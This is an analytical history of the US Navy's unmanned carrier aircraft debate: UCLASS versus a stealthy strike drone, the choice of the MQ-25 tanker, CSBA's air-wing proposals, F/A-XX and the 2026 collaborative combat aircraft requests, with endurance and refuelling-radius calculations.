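Vice Admiral Paul Grosklags, a senior Navy acquisition officer, had an advantage over Martinage because the Navy had reviewed preliminary designs from four companies. He testified that these designs already had the shape and propulsion path needed for better stealth later. He said it was not technically achievable to build an aircraft that could fly for 8 to 10 hours, carry 4,000 lb and "not be seen by anybody". Martinage wanted an aircraft stealthy enough to find and hit its target without being shot down, not an invisible one, and he told the subcommittee that industry had already demonstrated the technology. Because the designs and the stealth requirement were secret, it is impossible to tell from the public record who was right.

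Martinage's argument about weapons was stronger. Mark Andress, the Navy official responsible for the UCLASS requirements, first told the House Armed Services Committee hearing that the aircraft could carry much more than 1,000 lb and still fly for 14 hours. Grosklags then corrected him, saying the Navy would test the 14-hour endurance with a single 500-lb bomb on board and would not hold the manufacturer to it with a heavier load. Even the Navy's long-term goal for internal weapons was 2,000 lb, half of Martinage's 4,000 lb. The aircraft would also have two external mounts for 3,000 lb each, but weapons carried externally make an aircraft easier to see on radar.

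Brigadier General Joseph Guastella, who helped run the council's reviews, replied that the smaller load, two to four 500-lb guided bombs or four to eight smaller ones, was enough for the targets in the Navy's classified scenarios. Martinage thought four small bombs would never get through the defences of a modern Chinese destroyer. Andress expected UCLASS to fly with stealthy fighters and radar-jamming aircraft, which would make a small load more useful. But at 1,000 nm from the carrier, well beyond the F-35C's combat radius, the drone would be alone unless tankers refuelled the fighters.

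### Was the stealthy version more expensive?

Martinage denied that stealth was a main cause of the expense. He said that the price of such aircraft depends on their weight, and that coatings and specially shaped edges add only a little if the design's shape is right from the start. He gave no weight for either aircraft, so his rule does not show which would have been cheaper. His allies were less confident. Bryan McGrath (2014), in *Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike (UCLASS)*, accepted that the stealthy version would be more expensive and riskier to develop. Shawn Brimley of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, assumed for the sake of argument that it would cost 20 to 35% more, and said he would pay that.

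The Navy was counting something else, the cost of keeping an orbit occupied over the life of the programme. On that measure, Andress said, an 8-hour aircraft cost more than four times as much as the alternatives, partly because of the tankers and fuel it would need. A rough check is possible. The number of flights a day needed to hold one orbit is

*N* = 24/(*E* − 2*d*/*v*)

where *E* is endurance in hours, *d* the distance to the orbit and *v* the speed. At 600 nm and 450 knots, an 8-hour aircraft must make 4.5 flights a day and a 14-hour aircraft 2.1. At 1,200 nm the figures are 9 and 2.8. Extra flights therefore explain a ratio of two or three to one, and tankers would have to account for most of the rest. A 10-hour aircraft, also within Martinage's range, needs fewer than twice as many flights as a 14-hour one at either distance.

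These calculations apply only if the Navy wants permanent patrols. Breaking Defense's *Crunch Time For UCLASS* (2014) pointed out that the cost comparison would change if strike came first. O'Rourke warned that the Navy's definition of "affordable" was partly circular, because the Navy had derived it from the programme it already planned. He also reported that, by the Navy's own account, its analysis had found an 8-hour aircraft about as effective as a 14-hour one in three of the four tactical situations it examined and somewhat less effective in the other, which weakens the case for 14 hours.

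Martinage also argued that drones would save money because they have no pilots to train. The Navy buys enough of each crewed aircraft for all ten of its air wings, because pilots must train even when their carrier is in port. He reasoned that it could buy only enough drones for the carriers that can deploy at one time, which would mean about half as many aircraft, flying less than half as often. The reasoning is plausible, but the estimate of half depends on about five carriers being the most that would ever deploy together, and a major war might need more. Deck crews and fighter pilots would also have to practise working around the drones. The saving comes from leaving out the pilot, so the Navy's surveillance aircraft would have provided it too.

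### Did the carrier need its own surveillance drone?

Martinage argued that the Navy's UCLASS would duplicate aircraft the service was already buying. The Navy planned to buy 68 MQ-4C Tritons, large land-based drones that can watch the ocean for more than 30 hours at a time, and he calculated that three could cover one carrier group around the clock. The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, could add to this coverage from smaller warships. McGrath, a former destroyer captain, agreed and also pointed to the more than 100 crewed P-8 patrol aircraft on order.

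Grosklags replied that the Navy had considered both the Triton and the Fire Scout, and that neither could support a carrier in real time anywhere in the world. Martinage acknowledged that a carrier commander also has to ask someone else for a Triton. McGrath thought this was a poor reason to fill a crowded deck with surveillance drones, since the commander already relies on others for satellites and much of his fuel.

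The Navy had the stronger argument on one point, because Tritons need land bases. Martinage himself said that carriers do not depend on foreign bases, as Ehrhard and Work had, when Randy Forbes, the subcommittee's chairman, asked why the country needed a carrier drone if it was buying new bombers. The Triton's long endurance gives the Navy a wide choice of bases, but his objection is still weaker in remote seas than near established American airfields.

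Martinage suggested that the carrier could cover the overnight gap with a shorter-endurance drone if it kept its deck open three or four hours longer, or left room for one or two landings during the night. Each extra hour of flight operations takes an hour off the endurance the drone needs. Four would cut the Navy's 13.6 hours to 9.6, which a 10-hour aircraft could meet but an 8-hour one could not. Guastella accepted that an 8-to-10-hour aircraft might match the surveillance and strike abilities of the 14-hour one, but objected that it would need costly refuelling to fit the carrier's schedule.

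The officials also wanted UCLASS on a carrier by 2020, and Grosklags said the Navy could not test refuelling in time or within the budget. Andress saw the lower initial requirement as a way to get a first version to sea and improve it there. Asked whether aircraft built to the draft request would meet the Navy's longer-term goals, he said the request was "not designed" to do that. McGrath usually favoured such step-by-step improvement but opposed it here because he agreed with Martinage that the airframe could not be adapted later for the strike role. Brimley also agreed, and ranked endurance last among the aircraft's qualities.

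### Congress and the Pentagon intervene

CSBA had also tried to make its case through a public budget exercise. In early February 2014, analysts from four Washington think tanks each planned a future force within the legal limits on defence spending. CSBA's *The Next Carrier Air Wing* reported that every team cut at least two aircraft carriers and funded an unmanned carrier aircraft, and that two teams chose a stealthy UCAS over UCLASS. CSBA reasoned that it would take four UCLASS aircraft carrying 1,000 lb each to hit as many targets as one UCAS carrying 4,000 lb. The exercise shows that some outside analysts would give up carriers to pay for better aircraft. It is weak evidence about the design itself, because the teams were comparing concepts rather than finished aircraft.

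Congress was already uneasy about UCLASS, and a section of the defence act for fiscal year 2014 (*113th Congress Public Law 66*) set limits and reporting requirements for it. Defense Daily's *House Lawmakers Express Concerns On Navy's Unmanned Carrier Aircraft* reported that in the spring of 2014 the Seapower subcommittee considered language that faulted the Navy for neglecting defended airspace and asked Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel to look at the requirements again.

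The House passed its defence bill for the following year on 22 May by 325 votes to 98, as *H.R. 3979* (2014) records. Section 213 of the U.S. Congress' *Howard P. "Buck" McKeon National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2015* would stop the Navy from awarding a contract to develop the aircraft until 15 days after the Secretary of Defense sent Congress a completed review of the requirements. The House did not tell the Pentagon what the review should conclude. Under the section, the Navy could still ask companies for bids, as Grosklags confirmed at the hearing.

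Forbes wanted the review partly because the international situation had changed. O'Rourke noted that the UCLASS requirements came from analysis done between 2009 and 2011 and last updated in April 2013, before Russia annexed Crimea and China became more assertive in its nearby seas. Guastella answered that the council had examined the requirements six times in three years, most recently in February 2014, and that budget pressure was greater than ever.

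The Navy had expected to issue its final request within days of the hearing. But Robert Work, who had co-written CSBA's 2008 report and had recently become Deputy Secretary of Defense, held the request back while he studied the requirements. Forbes told Breaking Defense he had "no reason to believe" the reconsideration was genuine. By early 2015 the Pentagon was reviewing all its airborne surveillance programmes and the future of the carrier air wing, and the Navy had delayed the UCLASS contract by about three years, to fiscal year 2017.

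## The choice of a tanker and what followed, 2015–2026

In February 2016 the Pentagon announced that the Navy's unmanned carrier aircraft would be a tanker. Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, made the decision as a result of the review that had delayed UCLASS.

The new programme, the Carrier Based Aerial Refueling System (CBARS), was to refuel other carrier aircraft and do some surveillance. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in *Unmanned Carrier-Based Aircraft System* (2016) that the Navy had planned to spend over $3 billion developing UCLASS through fiscal year 2022. GAO listed $2.16 billion for CBARS from 2017 to 2021, with only $89 million in the first year. The periods differ, so the totals do not show how much the Navy saved. The Navy hoped to sign a contract early in fiscal year 2018 and have the tanker in service by the mid-2020s.

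### Work's reasons

Work later explained the decision to Jan Tegler of Aerospace America. By late 2015 the debate had lasted six years, and he counted three camps. One wanted a "very expensive" long-range strike aircraft that could get through sophisticated defences. The Obama White House wanted a less stealthy aircraft with even longer range, to hunt terrorists. The Navy wanted an aircraft to watch the area around the carrier, without having to integrate it with manned flight operations.

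Work asked the military chiefs and civilian officials what they needed, and they answered "stealth". When he asked how soon they could have an unmanned strike aircraft at least as stealthy as the F-35C, they told him it would take longer than speeding up F-35C purchases. He therefore sped up those purchases and looked at giving the Super Hornet extra fuel tanks, which left a cheaper role for the unmanned aircraft. A tanker would free the F/A-18s that were refuelling other aircraft and get the Navy used to unmanned aircraft on deck, so that it could go further with them if money allowed. USNI Blog's *We won't be launching sharks with lasers on their foreheads* (2016) noted that the same budget included more Super Hornets as well as faster F-35 purchases.

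This reasoning covers how soon the Navy could have stealth but not how far its aircraft could fly. In 2008 Work and Ehrhard had written that the F-35C would do little more than restore the range the Navy had lost. They had also written that an aircraft loitering inside defended airspace should have no tail fins, which the F-35C has. Without saying that the earlier argument was wrong, Work told Aerospace America that an unmanned strike aircraft "would be good", but said "I don't know how another program fits in".

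He was probably right that it would have taken longer. GAO had found in 2015 that the four companies' preliminary UCLASS designs were for an aircraft meant mainly for surveillance, so a change to strike would have forced the Navy to look again at the technology, the designs and the budget. The F-35C made its first operational deployment in 2021.

The Navy's case was also about speed. Vice Admiral Joseph Mulloy, who oversaw its spending plans, said in Breaking Defense's *Navy Hits Gas On Flying Gas Truck, CBARS* that the service had relaxed the stealth requirements and might ask for more fuel. All four UCLASS designs could meet the new requirements, and the Navy planned to combine five of its six usual reviews into one meeting. Mulloy put off the stealthy strike aircraft until the next generation of fighters: "We'll worry about the super stealth penetrator when we get to the NGAD". The NGAD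 (Next Generation Air Dominance) programme included F/A-XX, the Super Hornet's replacement.

Mulloy reported that senior congressional staff generally thought the Navy's argument was reasonable. Congress had recently been more ambitious, however. Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at CSBA, pointed out that it had added $300 million to UCLASS for fiscal year 2016, while the Navy planned to spend only the $135 million it had originally requested.

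### Could the tanker become a bomber?

Some supporters of a strike aircraft hoped the Navy could develop one from the tanker. In Breaking Defense's *CBARS Drone Under OSD Review; Can A Tanker Become A Bomber?* (2016), Jerry Hendrix, a retired Navy captain at the Center for a New American Security, said this depended on the kind of tanker. A "recovery tanker" circles near the carrier and refuels aircraft that are running low. A "mission tanker" goes with the strike aircraft towards the target, so it has to fly as high and as fast as they do. Hendrix thought the Navy could later give a mission tanker bombs, new electronics and stealth coatings.

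Martinage replied that this was possible only if the tanker had the outer shape and engine layout of a stealthy bomber from the start, which would make it a worse tanker. The best tanker would probably have long, slender wings, a tail and an exposed, efficient engine. The Navy could replace some of the tanker's fuel with weapons, but the aircraft would "never be 'stealthy' in an operationally meaningful sense". He had said much the same about UCLASS in 2014.

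He proposed starting instead with a strike aircraft, which he called the "A-X", that the Navy could easily modify into a tanker. He thought this would cost less than developing a tanker and later a separate bomber. Because of the work already done on stealthy designs, he thought the A-X tanker might even enter service before CBARS.

The tanker contest gives some evidence on both claims. Northrop Grumman, which had the most experience with a stealthy unmanned carrier aircraft, withdrew in late 2017. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2018) reported that the company had apparently concluded it could not efficiently turn the X-47B into a tanker. If so, the conversion was harder than Martinage expected, though a company can also withdraw because it dislikes the terms.

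In August 2018 Boeing won an $805 million contract for four aircraft, which the Navy had by then named the MQ-25 Stingray. Boeing had built its prototype for UCLASS, and the design is a compromise. The engine sits inside the body behind an intake flush with the upper surface, which helps hide the engine from radar. But the aircraft has the long wings and the tail that Martinage predicted, and it passes fuel through a hose from a pod under one wing. The Navy could hang missiles under the wings, as Mulloy said from the start, but making the MQ-25 stealthy from all sides would require a new airframe.

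### What refuelling adds

The benefit of a tanker depends on how far from the carrier it meets the other aircraft. Suppose a fighter has a combat radius *R* and fills up at a distance *d* on its way out. It then has enough fuel to fly 2*R*, and must use it to reach the target and return all the way to the ship. Its new radius is

*R* + *d*/2

If it can fill up again at the same place on the way back, it needs only enough fuel to get from the tanker to the target and back, so the radius becomes *R* + *d*. The Navy wanted the MQ-25 to deliver about 15,000 lb of fuel at 500 nm from the carrier. With a tanker at that distance, the radii are:

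| | No refuelling | Refuelling on the way out | Refuelling both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Hornet | 475 nm | 725 nm | 975 nm |
| F-35C | 650 nm | 900 nm | 1,150 nm |

These large gains require a lot of fuel. An F-35C holds nearly 20,000 lb and burns about 7,600 lb in 500 nm, assuming it uses fuel at a steady rate. At that rate, one MQ-25 can refill two F-35Cs on the way out, or one F-35C both ways. A strike by eight F-35Cs at 1,150 nm would take eight tanker loads.

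Even then, the fighters would fall 350 nm short of the Chinese mainland if the carrier launched them from 1,500 nm away, the near edge of the defences that Ehrhard and Work expected. The tanker could move farther forward, but it would have less fuel to give, and Martinage had estimated that Chinese fighters might keep tankers 750 to 1,000 nm from the coast. A tanker 500 nm ahead of the carrier would already be at the outer end of that range.

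Extra fuel does not make a fighter harder to detect or shoot down. Martinage accepted that the tanker would free Super Hornets from refuelling other aircraft and extend the air wing's range, but objected that it did nothing to help aircraft survive against modern air defences. Fighters can partly compensate by firing long-range missiles from outside those defences, but such missiles are expensive and hard to use against moving targets, as Gunzinger described in 2010.

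The MQ-25 does have the advantage of needing no airfield on land, unlike the Air Force tankers in CSBA's earlier examples. The strike aircraft CSBA wanted would have benefited from this too.

### CSBA's air wing for 2040

By February 2019 CSBA had included the MQ-25 in its plans. *Regaining the High Ground at Sea*, by Clark, Lemon and colleagues (2018), released that month, proposed a complete carrier air wing for 2040. CSBA chose that year because the F/A-18s would have retired and aircraft whose development began at once could be in service in useful numbers. The analysts first examined trends in strategy, technology and threats, then worked out how carriers would need to fight, and chose aircraft to suit. Clark warned that the carrier's pre-eminence would "soon come to an end" without dramatic changes to its air wings.

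Host, in *New report suggests different US Navy carrier air wing mix*, compared the proposal with the Navy's plan:

| | CSBA's proposal | Navy's plan |
|---|---|---|
| F-35C | 10 | 20 |
| F/A-XX | 10 | 24, or Super Hornets |
| Unmanned strike aircraft | 18 | none |
| Unmanned electronic-attack aircraft | 6 | none |
| Total | 44 | 44 |

The Navy's total leaves out its EA-18G Growlers, the crewed aircraft that jam enemy radars. Unmanned aircraft make up more than half of CSBA's total, compared with one squadron in five in Ehrhard and Work's 2008 plan.

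CSBA gave each type a more specialised job than the Navy's fighters have. The F/A-XX would be a long-range fighter for defeating enemy aircraft. The unmanned aircraft would fly long patrols to search for aircraft, ships and submarines, and would also strike targets. According to Host, CSBA calculated that this air wing could deliver its weapons twice as far as the Navy's, or stay on station much longer, while carrying about the same total weight.

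The MQ-25 was to help aircraft reach patrol stations 1,000 nm from the carrier. CSBA still wanted unmanned aircraft for the patrols because manned fighters had too little range, even with refueling. An F-35C that refuels 500 nm from the carrier on the way out and again on the way back can reach such a station, but has fuel for only about 40 minutes there at 450 knots. A Super Hornet refueling at the same distance cannot reach the station and return to the tanker. Either could have more time on station if the tanker flew closer to it, but that would carry risks.

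The claim of double the reach is harder to judge because neither F/A-XX nor the unmanned strike aircraft existed. CSBA could assume a long range for the aircraft it proposed, while the Navy plan it used for comparison might still include Super Hornets. Much of the advantage could disappear if the Navy bought 24 long-range F/A-XXs. Work's objection about money also applies, since the proposal requires two new combat aircraft as well as the tanker.

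Clark later made the argument at the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. He and Timothy Walton presented a follow-up study there in July 2022, which again found that the Navy's air wings were unsuited to a war with China, according to Seapower's *Analysts Carrier Air Wings Need Sustained Extended Range to Counter China*.

### The MQ-25 runs late

Refuelling itself was the easier part. In April 2015 an X-47B took fuel from a tanker in flight, the test that Ehrhard and Work had wanted the Navy to restore. In June 2021 Boeing's MQ-25 prototype, T1, refuelled a Super Hornet.

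The aircraft the Navy ordered took much longer to fly. The first MQ-25A flew for about two hours on 25 April 2026 from Boeing's site at Mascoutah, Illinois. Navy and Boeing operators directed it from a ground station while checking its engine, controls and handling (U.S. Navy, *MQ-25A Stingray achieves successful first flight*, 2026). By 10 July it had made a second flight, in which it raised and lowered its landing gear (Heckert, *MQ-25A Stingray completes second test flight*, 2026). The aircraft flies itself, and the operators send it commands instead of steering it.

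Work had called 2026 surprisingly late for the tanker to become operational and hoped the Navy could do better. The Maritime Executive's *One Step Forward, One Step Back for U.S. Navy's Next Carrier-Based Drone* (2026) reported that the date had slipped again, to 2029, partly because of production problems. That is about 14 years after Work chose the tanker as something the Navy could have "relatively quickly". Meanwhile, refuelling takes up about a third of a carrier's F/A-18s, by the same article's estimate.

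The delay weakens Work's case, because the Navy gave up the strike aircraft partly to get something simpler into service early. It does not prove that a strike aircraft would have been ready sooner, since that aircraft would have needed the same work on the carriers and control stations, and also stealth, weapons and targeting software.

The Navy has made more progress with controlling the aircraft from ships. In a test it announced on 19 October 2026, the carrier USS *Ronald Reagan*, under way in the Pacific, took control by satellite of an MQ-25A more than 2,100 miles away in Illinois. Seapower's *MQ-25A Remotely Controlled By At-Sea Aircraft Carrier Control Station* (2026), a Navy release, describes the link as a network of many satellites in low orbit. Such a network would be harder to destroy than a few large satellites. The release mentions no flight or jamming, so Cote's worry about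 attacks on the data links remains.

Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom* reported in November 2026 that Boeing and the Navy were preparing for the MQ-25A's first visit to a carrier. D'Urso's (2026) *MQ-25 Stingray Demonstrator Seen Embarked on USS Nimitz* reported that the T1 demonstrator had already been to sea, most recently on USS *Nimitz* for a fleet exercise. The Navy had earlier planned to buy 76 MQ-25s in all.

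### F/A-XX keeps its pilot

Ten years passed before the Navy awarded a contract for the "super stealth penetrator" that Mulloy had put off in 2016. The Pentagon tried to put F/A-XX on hold indefinitely because it feared the programme would compete for resources with the Air Force's new fighter, the F-47, but Congress kept the programme going. On 29 September 2026 the Navy gave Boeing a contract worth more than $20 billion to develop the aircraft. According to *Department of War and U.S. Navy Award Boeing Contract for F/A-XX* (2026), Boeing is to start delivering it in the 2030s to replace the Super Hornet and the Growler.

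The Navy's choice of Boeing for the F/A-XX surprised many observers, who had expected Northrop Grumman to win because Boeing was already building the F-47. *Why was the US Navy's F/A-XX programme awarded to Boeing?* (2026) listed Boeing's trouble with other military aircraft and noted that even the MQ-25, one of its more successful programmes, had run into technical, manufacturing, cost and schedule problems.

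F/A-XX will have a pilot, which the Navy's 2007 aviation plan had left undecided, and its range will fall well short of what CSBA wanted. Rear Admiral Michael Donnelly, then the Navy's director of air warfare, said in April 2025 that it would probably fly about 25% farther than current aircraft without refuelling. Even if he was comparing it with the F-35C, its radius would be only about 810 nm. Refuelling 500 nm from the carrier on the way out and back would raise that to 1,310 nm, still less than the 1,500 nm that Ehrhard and Work had wanted from a UCAS without refuelling.

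### The Navy asks for a combat drone again

Meanwhile, the Navy returned to the idea of armed unmanned aircraft. In September 2025 it hired Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics and Northrop Grumman to draw up concepts for collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), similar to the Air Force's unmanned escorts. *The US Navy is eyeing next-gen carrier-based drones* (Peck, 2026) reported that a July 2026 request to industry covered strike, anti-submarine warfare and refuelling. *US Navy seeks drone fleets that can fight, refuel and resupply ships* (Udinmwen, 2026) gave the desired reach as 1,150 miles (1,000 nm).

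In a second, more specific request on 31 August, the Navy asked for two prototypes within three years that could use a catapult and arresting wires and would take up no more room than an existing fighter. *Navy Seeks Carrier-Based Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026) reported that each was to carry four weapons of up to 2,500 lb under its wings or body, and that the target price was $30 million. The Navy no longer set a combat radius. It asked companies to state the longest one they could offer with weapons, 30 minutes on station and a fuel reserve (Peck, 2026, *US Navy unveils new specs for carrier-based Collaborative Combat Aircraft*).

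Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Navy Sounds Like It Now Wants The Air Combat Drone*, likened the requested drone to the X-47B. The two are similar in range and striking power, though the new drone's 10,000 lb of weapons is more than twice the 4,500 lb that the X-47B's weapons bays were designed to hold, and ten times the internal load the Navy first wanted UCLASS to carry.

The important difference is stealth. Ehrhard, Work and Martinage all wanted an aircraft that carried its weapons inside and could survive for hours within enemy defences. Gossrow (2026) noted in *U.S. Navy RFI Details Plans for Carrier Collaborative Combat Aircraft* that the Navy would accept a less stealthy design, with no internal weapons bay, in return for a lower price. Such an aircraft would be better suited to launching long-range missiles from outside the defences, or to missions on which the Navy could accept losing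 it.

William Toti, performing the duties of Under Secretary of the Navy, took the second view at a Senate hearing on 19 November 2026. He said carriers needed "low-cost, attritable assets", meaning aircraft cheap enough to risk losing. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy CCA Plans Will Not Wait For F/A-XX Next Generation Fighter*, reported that Toti expected the drones to be ready before F/A-XX and to fly first with the F-35C. Toti called the Navy's programmes "still nascent" and said the Air Force was leading. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Looking To Field 'Surrogate' CCAs As Program Begins* had reported in September that the Navy was looking for stand-in drones to practise with while it developed its own.
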